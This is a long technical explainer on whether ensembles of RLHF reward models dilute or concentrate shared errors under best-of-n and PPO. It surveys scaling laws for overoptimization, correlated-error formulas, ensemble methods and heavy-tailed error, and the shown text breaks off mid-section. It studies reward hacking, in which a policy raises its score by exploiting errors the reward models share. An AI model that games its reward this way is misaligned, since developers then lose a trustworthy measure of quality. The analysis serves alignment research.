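# Do separate reward models share errors, and does selecting on several at once dilute or concentrate them?

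## How reward models are trained, and how selecting on their scores goes wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which serves as an estimate of how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models because most of the qualities they want in a response, such as helpfulness and clarity, have no formula, and paying people to judge every response produced in training would cost too much. Instead, they collect a limited set of human or AI judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

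A reward model's score never exactly matches a response's true quality, and the difference is the model's error. This error does little harm until someone selects responses by their scores. The top-scoring responses are then a mix of good ones and ones the model overrates. Developers therefore often use several reward models, hoping that when one overrates a response, the others will score it fairly. Whether this works depends on how much the models' errors overlap and how selection affects the shared errors.

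### Training on pairwise preferences

The usual training data are comparisons: a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the one that a person or another AI model preferred. To turn comparisons into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the probability that response i beats response j is

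P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where r_i and r_j are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the network to make −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) as small as possible on average over the dataset, which widens the lead of preferred responses over rejected ones.

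The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change the result. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the added constant can differ from one prompt to the next. We therefore can't conclude that an answer scoring 3 on a cooking question is better than one scoring 1 on a tax question.

The unknown constant in a reward model's scores is harmless when there is only one model, because selection compares responses to the same prompt. Averaging the scores of several models is also safe, because the constants combine into another constant and don't change the order of the responses. But if selection uses the lowest score and one model's scores on a prompt are all lower than the others', that model always supplies the minimum and the other models have no effect. Anyone using this rule has to make the scores comparable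 first.

### Two ways of optimizing against a score

Best-of-n is the simpler method. The developer draws n responses from the language model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from its ordinary output. The standard measure of this difference is the KL divergence. To compute it, divide each response's probability under selection by its original probability, take the logarithm, and average over the selected responses.

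For best-of-n there is a formula. Describe each response by its rank u among all the responses the model could give, from 0 for the lowest-scoring to 1 for the highest. An ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over winners, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That last average works out at −1/n, and so

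KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 and 10 nats for best-of-60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula overestimates the divergence because the same response can be drawn more than once, and the gap is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely response. The gap is usually negligible for paragraph-length answers but may not be for one-word answers.

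Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, step by step, toward higher scores. Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 subtract a penalty for drift, according to Lambert, so that training maximizes

average score − λ · KL(new model, starting model)

The ideal solution to this problem is to multiply the starting model's probability for each response by e^(score/λ), then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. A small λ lets the scores dominate, while a large λ keeps the model near where it began. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows why an overrated response is dangerous, since any error that raises its score also raises its probability exponentially.

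### The gold reward model experiment

With enough optimization by either method, true quality stops rising and then falls, while the score keeps climbing. This is called overoptimization. Practitioners had often seen it, but measuring it is expensive because it takes a great many human judgments at every level of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90% of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which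 later tested ensembles in the same design, explains that the proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the gold score of the starting model to zero, they found that two curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

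Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it, and each method has its own values for both. Quality peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β. It returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the peak distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it reaches β times that distance. The decline is slower than for best-of-n, and quality returns to its starting level only at e times the peak distance.

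The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the start, where it has an implausible infinite slope. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

Larger reward models did better, and the coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size and only β fell as the reward model grew, which by the formula above moves the peak to a larger KL divergence and a higher gold score. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Going over the same data four times gave no improvement, while four times as much fresh data gave a substantial one. A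 larger language model started out better and so gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same.

Two findings complicate the use of KL divergence as a measure of distance. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a given d doesn't correspond to the same improvement for both methods. The KL penalty also didn't increase quality at a given distance, and its effect was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this second result may depend on their training settings.

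One of their sample questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among the language model's first ten responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among a hundred, it scored one about a tornado highest, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top response was a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, so the gold model overrated the pothole too. Single questions are noisy, but this one illustrates a weakness of the whole design, which is that errors shared by the proxy and the gold model count as quality. Gao and colleagues list substantial correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not carry over to real settings. Counting shared errors as quality is a serious limitation for a study of those errors, and it tends to make proxies look more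 trustworthy than they are.

### Noise and the decline

Why does quality fall at all? Random error alone would not do it. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then of any gain in score that selection achieves, a fraction

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

is real on average, and the rest is overstatement, the amount by which the selected response's score exceeds its true quality. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. That is a disappointment, but quality still rises with every increase in the score.

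Something else must make the measured curves turn down, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses drifting away from those the reward model saw in training. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, and optimization eventually produces answers so long that this is no longer true. They interpret the shortfall in α as mostly due to noise and β as mostly due to the failure of such rules. This distinction matters when adding a second reward model, because averaging reduces noise that differs between the models, but two models trained on the same data could easily have learned the same rule about length.

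### What later work confirms and revises

The same rise and fall in quality has appeared well outside the original setup, even where there is no separate reward model to exploit. Direct alignment algorithms, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), train the language model directly on preference pairs, and the reward is only implicit in how far the model's probabilities have moved. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, ran three such algorithms on a summarization task with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and runs with loose limits on KL often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning curve fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form,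 fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in the reinforcement learning curve doesn't seem to mean much.

For two of the three algorithms, the researchers also found little or no relation between how accurately the implicit reward ranked preference pairs and how good the resulting model was. Accurate ranking therefore does not show that a reward will remain reliable when a model is optimized against it.

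Theory now gives some support to the best-of-n form at small KL divergences, though it doesn't cover the later collapse in quality. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, showed that under the ideal solution to KL-penalized training, true quality changes by A·√KL + B·KL plus smaller terms. This is Gao's quadratic in √KL, with a finite slope at the origin. The coefficient A equals √2 times the correlation between score and quality, in units of the standard deviation of quality. B depends on how quality behaves among high-scoring responses, so two reward models with the same correlation can have different curves. In tests on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, including B cut the prediction error by 8 to 44% at a KL divergence of 0.10, the largest they checked systematically. Even best-of-2 has a larger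 KL divergence, about 0.19.

The part that Gao and colleagues left most open was data. They reported that α and β did not vary with dataset size as cleanly as with model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a law for it: the attainable gain grows like

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. The argument treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. A policy that may move only K nats from its starting point can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations of quality, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, the best of which is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. Whichever limit is lower binds. Spending more KL than about log M therefore buys nothing and risks overoptimization.

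The researchers tested the data half of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels were free of noise, the peak gold score followed √log M with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, and the experiment could not distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to M or √M clearly did not fit. The law still fit, though slightly less closely, after the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

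Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4. The ceiling in this theory applies to any use of the M comparisons. Within its assumptions, a developer who adds more reward models trained on the same comparisons can get closer to the ceiling but cannot raise it.

Retraining the reward model is another remedy. Under the original laws, if a developer covers the distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be βd log k higher than if they covered it in one round, provided the coefficients stay constant. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) supports the direction of this prediction. It reports that overoptimization decreases over repeated rounds but does not disappear, and that later rounds bring smaller gains.

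In this research, the KL penalty appears less effective than its popularity suggests. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) adds a theoretical objection to the penalty, alongside Gao's finding about early stopping. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme errors much more common than under a normal curve, a language model can reach very high scores with little KL divergence and no gain in quality.

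### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Testing whether two reward models are independent requires comparing their errors, not just correlating their scores. The scores of two good models should correlate even if their errors are unrelated, because both models track true quality, and two perfect models would agree completely.

Two pairs of reward models can have equally correlated scores but differently correlated errors. Suppose the variance of each model's score comes from true quality, error shared by both models in the pair, and error separate to each model. In hypothetical pair A, the shares are 80% quality, no shared error and 20% separate error. In pair B, they are 50% quality, 30% shared error and 20% separate error. The scores correlate at 0.8 in both pairs, because shared error raises the correlation as much as true quality does. The errors correlate at 0 in pair A and 0.6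 in pair B. Adding more models of the same kind would bring pair A's average arbitrarily close to true quality, but more than a third of the variance in pair B's average would still be error.

Telling the pairs apart requires a measure of true quality to subtract from each score, whether human ratings, a checker of correct answers or a gold model, and any error in that measure carries over into the estimate. Choi and colleagues make explicit that error can also correlate with quality, as when a reward model scores good responses too highly. Such a model may still pick the right response, because errors do damage only when they change the order of the responses.

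### Ensembles, composite rewards and a question in two parts

Developers combine reward models for two purposes. An ensemble consists of several reward models that estimate the same target, typically trained on the same or similar preferences, so when they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A composite reward combines scores for different objectives, such as correctness and brevity, into one number. Disagreement between these scores is normal, since a long correct answer should score well on correctness and badly on brevity. The rule for combining them determines how much each score counts.

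Composite rewards can be overoptimized too. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained a small dialogue model on two rewards, one for matching the wording of a reference reply and one for matching its intent. Optimizing either reward alone raised a separate evaluation score up to a point and then lowered it. When the researchers modeled that score as a function of both rewards, the best point differed from the one the two separate peaks would predict, which they attribute to the correlation between the rewards. A stopping point that is safe for one reward may therefore be wrong once another is added, though this is a single case study that used automatic metrics instead of human judgment.

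For either kind of combination, asking whether several models "help" runs two questions together. One is whether using several reduces the total error that optimization exploits. The other is whether it changes what that error consists of. The answers can point in opposite directions, as pair B shows. Suppose a developer runs best-of-16, first on a single reward model of that kind and then on the mean of four, with everything normally distributed. The best of 16 draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the gain divides among the components in proportion to their variance:

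| Average gain from best-of-16 | One reward model | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Shared error | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Separate error | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Total overstatement | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The unit is one standard deviation of a single model's score. Averaging the four models' scores leads to a better selected response, and the score overstates its quality by less. But shared error rises from 60% of the overstatement to 86%. It also grows slightly in absolute terms, because averaging reduces the models' separate errors and selection then acts more strongly on both quality and shared error. Comparing the four models' scores will not reveal the shared error, because it affects them all in the same way.

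## The case that several reward models dilute exploitation

Much of a reward model's error depends on its random initial weights, the order of its training examples, and which mislabeled pairs it happened to memorize. If these differ in a second model, there is no particular reason to expect it to overrate the same responses. Supporters of ensembles conclude that several models are much harder to exploit than one, because a response gets an undeserved high score only when the models' errors coincide.

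Suppose each of five reward models badly overrates 10% of responses, independently of the others, and a developer draws 12,500 responses to a prompt. Each model overrates about 1,250 of them. The chance that all five overrate a given response is 1 in 100,000, so the expected number of such responses is 0.125, and usually there are none to select.

The result of this calculation depends entirely on the models' errors being independent, which is unlikely to be fully true of models trained on the same data. The general case needs a formula that allows for correlation.

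### The variance of an averaged error

Take J reward models whose errors each have variance s², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two different models. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here that means J variances of s² each and J(J−1) covariances that average ρs². Dividing the sum by J, to turn it into a mean, divides its variance by J², and so

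variance of the mean error = s²(1/J + (J−1)ρ/J)

If ρ is 0, this is s²/J, so the developer can make the error as small as they like by adding models. If ρ is 1, it is s² for any J, so extra models don't help. For values in between, the first term approaches 0 as J grows and the second approaches ρs², so adding models can't reduce the total below ρs².

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same result as an effective number of models, meaning the number of models with independent errors that would give the same variance:

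effective number = J / (1 + (J−1)ρ)

Survey statisticians make an equivalent correction when respondents come in clusters, since ten people from one household provide less information than ten strangers. As J grows, the effective number of models approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, five models are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and the limit is 10. With ρ = 0.4, five are equivalent to 1.9, and the limit is 2.5. The case for ensembles is therefore strong when ρ is small but modest otherwise. Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of only about 1.5 for one panel of four evaluators.

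### What selection does with the error that remains

How much a lower error variance improves selection depends on ρ. Suppose true quality and each model's error have variance 1, everything is normally distributed, and quality is independent of error. The developer again keeps the highest-scoring of 16 responses, whose score is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. If the models' average error has variance v, the score has variance 1 + v, so the expected gain in quality is 1.766/√(1 + v), and the score overstates quality by an average of v times that gain.

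| Reward models | Variance of mean error | Gain in quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Five, ρ = 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.32 |

Selecting on a perfect score would gain 1.77. Five models with independent errors close most of the gap between one model and a perfect score. Five models whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.4 close only about a third of it, but they still cut the overstatement by 40%. Adding more such models helps little, even if the number is unlimited.

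The advantage persists as the search gets larger. Afrin and Shihab prove a bound on overstatement that holds for any number of candidates n, and the proof is short. The overstatement of the selected response cannot exceed the largest mean error among the candidates. For any positive number t, e raised to t times that largest error is no more than the sum of the same expression over all n candidates. For normal errors with variance v, each term in the sum averages e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the largest error averages at most (log n)/t + tv/2, and choosing t to make this as small as possible gives

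expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log n)

The same bound holds for any errors whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The quality lost by not picking the best candidate is at most twice this bound. In simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. The bound is loose because the winning response is seldom the one with the largest error.

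The bound grows with the square root of log n, so going from 16 candidates to 12,500 raises it by just 84%. Since v is s² divided by the effective number, an ensemble equivalent to m independent models can search n^m candidates with the same bound that a single model has for n. Five models with ρ = 0.4 could search about 207 candidates with the bound that one model has for 16, and five with independent errors could search about a million. This is probably the best argument for ensembles, because a modest reduction in error allows a much larger search.

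The bound depends on two assumptions that RLHF may not satisfy. The first is that errors are not heavy-tailed. The bound fails if they are, which is the case *Catastrophic Goodhart* analyzes. The second is that the error variance stays the same as the search proceeds. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same conditions given everything the search has already found. Under reinforcement learning, errors may well grow as responses drift away from familiar ones.

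### Five reward models that differ only by seed

The most direct test of the idea in language models is still *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The researchers used Pythia, a family of small open language models. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. Human annotators in such work agree with one another only about 60 to 75% of the time, so the researchers also made a version with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

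They trained five reward models on each version, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. The five had the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which changed the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. An ensemble can hardly have less variety than this, so any benefit here should be a low estimate of what ensembles can do.

The experiment compared three combining rules. For k models with scores R_1 to R_k on a response:

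- Mean: (R_1 + … + R_k)/k
- Worst-case: the lowest of R_1, …, R_k
- Uncertainty-weighted: the mean minus λ times the variance of the k scores, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response

Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another 1.5. The mean ranks the first response higher, 2 to 1.5, because of one model's high score. The worst-case rule ranks the second higher, 1.5 to 1. The uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 also ranks the second higher, since it gives the first response 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 and the second 1.5.

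With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, all three rules did better than the average single model. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The difference looks smaller in head-to-head comparisons with noisy labels, where the response an ensemble picked had the higher gold score on about 58% of prompts. The benefit persisted for larger reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, where the mean and uncertainty-weighted rules won 72 to 74% of the time.

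The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization at any n the researchers tried, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. An average of five scores still includes a fifth of any one model's overrating, and a large enough search can find a response that one model overrates so much that a fifth of the error is enough to make it win.

The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality significantly. With noisy labels, the mean did best with a penalty of 0.1. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the ensembles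 with a small penalty stayed close to their best scores.

The researchers also measured how far the five scores diverged during PPO. When they optimized the mean on noisy labels, the variance among the scores grew about 2.5 times, but under the uncertainty-weighted rule it grew by only about 20%. Optimizing the mean evidently moved the language model toward responses that some of the five reward models overrated and others did not. Ensembles are supposed to remove separate errors like these, which caused a good part of the damage in this experiment.

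With an ensemble, the developer also does not have to guess which training run produced a robust reward model. Among the five models, the one with the worst loss on held-out comparisons was robust to overoptimization, while others with lower losses were not. If ordinary validation cannot identify the robust model in advance, it is sensible to use all of them.

Four models did noticeably better than three, but five were mostly no better than four. A fifth model would cut the variance of the mean error by 20% if the models' errors were independent, but by only about 5% if the correlation between them were 0.4. The plateau therefore fits substantially correlated errors, though it doesn't prove them, since adding models brings diminishing returns even when errors are independent.

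### How fast a growing ensemble converges

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (December 2026), Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues treat reward models as independent draws from a distribution, such as repeated training runs with fresh seeds. Let r̄ be the average score over that distribution. They prove that as the number of models J grows, the true quality achieved by optimizing the models' mean score approaches that achieved by optimizing r̄, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√J. If r̄ equals true quality, the ensemble approaches what a perfect reward model would achieve.

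The proof has two parts. First, if two sets of scores differ little on the starting model's responses, then optimizing either gives nearly the same true quality. More exactly, the difference in quality is at most a constant times the standard deviation of true quality times the root-mean-square difference between the scores. Second, the mean of J independent draws differs from r̄ by an amount that shrinks as 1/√J, so halving that difference takes four times as many models. This rate follows from the variance formula above with ρ = 0.

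The theorem adds to earlier arguments for ensembles, which were mostly experimental, but it gives no practical guide to how many models are enough. The constant can be as large as e^(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest possible score and λ is here the strength of the KL penalty. With B = 5 and λ = 1, that is about 22,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles. They also assume an exact solution to the KL-penalized problem, but in their tests only best-of-n came close to that optimum, while PPO and two other training methods fell well short. The result therefore describes best-of-n better than it describes reinforcement learning.

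This argument depends on whether r̄ equals true quality. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that if the training runs share a bias, the ensemble converges just as quickly to the results of optimizing the biased average. New seeds change the random effects of training, but r̄ still includes any mistake in the training data that every run learns.

### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of k separate reward models takes about k times as much computing to train and run as a single model, because all k models must be trained and must then score every response that training produces. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, measured a 4.04-fold slowdown for an ensemble of four. Several groups have tried to get the benefit of an ensemble with less computing, by having the models share most of their parameters or by merging them into one.

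In the simplest method, the members share the whole network except the final layer, or head, which turns the network's internal representation into a score. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three heads reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models under PPO, with one pass through the training data instead of three. But the heads all use the same representation, so they share its flaws.

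LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, allows somewhat more variety. It leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each member. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three-member ensembles built as separate models, as heads on one network, and with LoRA, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and GPT-4 as the judge. With best-of-n, the LoRA ensemble matched the three separate models, and both did better than the three heads. With PPO, memory limits ruled out three separate models, and LoRA did better than the other options. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the LoRA version averaged 4.35 ± 0.12 and the three-head version 4.20 ± 0.10, so that difference could easily be chance. The adapters did poorly unless the shared network was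 first trained to predict rewards. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) cites criticism that the members of plain LoRA ensembles are too alike, along with a proposal to make them differ more during training.

Weight averaging combines several reward models into one that takes no more compute to run than a single member. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network, varying the learning rate, dropout rate, data order and starting checkpoint, then averaged their weights parameter by parameter. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would produce a useless model, but the weights of fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network stay close enough together that the averaged model is at least about as accurate as its members.

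On a summarization task, a language model trained against a reward model made by averaging the weights of several others won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. Averaging six models worked better than averaging two. Averaging ten delayed the eventual decline in performance but didn't raise its peak, perhaps because the four additional models were individually less accurate. Weight averaging also beat averaging the models' scores, but the researchers used only two models for score averaging to save computing resources.

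They explain the advantage with a simplified model in which each training run learns to use a given feature of the response with probability p. Averaging the reward models' scores gives that feature an influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights gives it an influence proportional to p², because the feature has to survive in two layers of the network. For a quirk that one run in ten learns, weight averaging thus reduces the influence from 0.1 to 0.01. This fits the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped, where weight averaging reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than score averaging did. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence of 1 under both methods, so weight averaging is better than score averaging at reducing separate errors but doesn't reduce errors that all the runs share.

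*Alignment Tampering* (2026) gives an example of the universal kind. All the reward models in its tests, including WARM's average, scored biased responses above unbiased ones. Under PPO, the share of biased responses rose with every reward model, and much faster with WARM than with the two other methods designed to make reward models robust.

The latest variant merges parts of a model instead of whole models. Fu and Xue copy certain layers of a network into eight "experts", one of which is always active while the other seven switch on for particular inputs. After training on preference data, they merge the experts back into a single ordinary network. Training takes twice as long as for a plain reward model, compared with four times as long for a four-model ensemble. Scoring takes the same time as with a plain reward model.

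With GPT-4.1 nano as judge, a language model trained on the best version of the merged reward model beat one trained on the mean of four reward models on 22.0% of prompts, lost on 17.6% and tied on the rest. A version with fewer active experts won on 11.8% and lost on 17.1% against the same ensemble. Roughly matching the ensemble with a quarter of the compute is a useful result. The larger margins over a single reward model are less impressive because that baseline was weak. On one helpfulness benchmark, it picked the preferred response only 44.6% of the time, which is below chance. Gold scores under the merged model still declined after their peak.

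These methods save money largely by making the members more alike, which, by the variance formula, reduces the benefit of having several. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, but separate pretraining is the most expensive way to make members differ.

### Old reward models as an ensemble

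A developer who retrains the reward model in every round of RLHF ends up with an ensemble of reward models without extra training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested whether this ensemble is worth using. Over four rounds, it compared the latest reward model alone with three ways of combining all the models so far: averaging their scores, taking their worst-case score, and averaging their weights.

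With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither the mean nor weight averaging was significantly better than the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, the combinations improved considerably, and the mean and worst-case rules gained the most. By the fourth round they approached the best method in the study, which was to train one new reward model on the preference data from all rounds.

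Pooling lets a single model learn from every comparison collected so far, while the earlier models in an ensemble learned from only some of them. The test is also somewhat unfavorable to ensembles, because their earlier members were trained on the outputs of earlier language models and may score the current one's outputs inaccurately.

### When the gold model shares the bias

The main objection to this evidence is the weakness of Gao and colleagues' design, which counts an error as quality if the gold model shares it. The gold model in the Pythia experiment learned from human preferences. If the raters favored long or confident answers, the gold model probably does too, and its labels pass that preference on to the smaller models. Overoptimization can then seem to disappear while real quality is falling.

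The earlier illustration shows how large the distortion could be. If the gold model has exactly the error shared by the five models with ρ = 0.4, overstatement measured against the gold model falls from 0.75 with one model to 0.17 with five, a cut of more than three quarters. Measured against true quality, it falls from 1.25 to 0.74, a cut of about 40%, so the ensemble helps, but by a much smaller proportion than the experiment would show.

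Adding label noise does not answer the objection, because flipping a quarter of the labels at random favors no particular kind of response. Tired or hurried people make systematic mistakes. Ramé and colleagues mention length, bullet points and politeness as criteria that annotators fall back on. Studies of other ensembles have versions of the same problem. In the WARM experiments, the language model that labeled the training data also judged the final comparisons. Fu and Xue trained their gold model on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to evaluate.

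A published sample from the Pythia experiment shows what a gold model can miss. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the language model trained with PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma is a major hub. The models trained with the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules did not repeat themselves, and the researchers describe such outputs as strong. But those two models put the airport 43 and 70 miles from the city. The actual distance is about 14 miles, so the repetitive answer, which gave 10, was the closest of the three. One sample proves little, and a language model this small may not have been able to answer better. Still, a reward model that can catch repetition may lack the knowledge to catch a wrong distance.

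A gold model's errors can also make ensembles look worse than they are. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the gold model's error is independent of the other models' errors, subtracting its score from theirs adds the same amount to every error variance and covariance, which is indistinguishable from an error that all the models share. Which distortion is larger depends on where the gold model's errors come from. When the gold model also labels the training data, a bias it shares with the reward models seems more likely than independent noise.

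Measuring quality without a learned model avoids this objection. Afrin and Shihab did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They drew 32 solutions to each problem from a small language model and used five automatic judges to select among them, individually and in every combination. On 120 test problems, selecting by the mean score of all five judges gave a correct solution 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for individual judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). Overstatement fell by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139). Length and politeness don't affect whether the program marks an answer correct, so this benefit cannot come from a bias that the judges and the measure share. However, the benefit is small and was measured on a single task, and the language model got only 3% of its solutions right.

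## The case that optimization finds the errors reward models share

Skeptics of ensembles argue that shared errors are the ones that matter, because averaging doesn't remove them and a language model trained against the average can still raise its score by producing whatever all the reward models overrate.

The 16-candidate example from the previous section gives an idea of how much of the selected error is of this kind. As before, true quality and each model's error have variance 1, everything is normally distributed, and any two models' errors correlate at ρ. Each model's error then consists of a shared part with variance ρ, identical in every model, and a separate part with variance 1 − ρ. Averaging J models divides only the separate variance by J, so the mean error has variance

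v = ρ + (1 − ρ)/J

which is the earlier variance formula rearranged. Selection again divides the gain in score among the components in proportion to their variance. The selected response therefore contains, on average,

shared error = 1.766ρ / √(1 + v)

separate error = 1.766(1 − ρ) / (J√(1 + v))

With ρ = 0.4, the figures are:

| Average in the selected response | One model | Five models | Unlimited models |
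|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| Shared error | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Separate error | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Total error | 1.25 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Shared portion of the error | 40% | 77% | 100% |

Going from one model to five cuts total error by 40%, so the ensemble does dilute exploitation. But the remaining error is more concentrated in mistakes that all the models make. This shared error rises from 0.50 to 0.57, and from 40% of the total to 77%.

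As in the earlier comparison of one reward model with the mean of four, removing the errors that the models don't share raises both quality and shared error, here by 15% each. Each unit of real improvement still comes with 0.4 units of shared error, however many models the developer adds.

A larger search doesn't change these percentages either. Choosing among 12,500 candidates instead of 16 would more than double every amount in the table. In this example, averaging concentrates the error and optimization only magnifies it. To show that optimization itself favors shared errors, or that it eventually lowers quality, we need a different account of how errors behave.

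### Two ways for quality to fall

Under the normal model, quality cannot rise and then fall. That pattern could come from heavy-tailed errors, or from errors that grow as responses move away from the training data.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* explains why a KL penalty fails when a reward model's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. If training makes those responses appear 1% of the time and changes nothing else, the average score rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. Average quality hardly changes, because 99% of responses are the same as before. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average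 error by at most 0.55.

Rarer and more extreme errors require even less KL divergence. Making errors above a million appear once in 100,000 responses also raises the average score by more than 10, and requires about 0.0003 nats.

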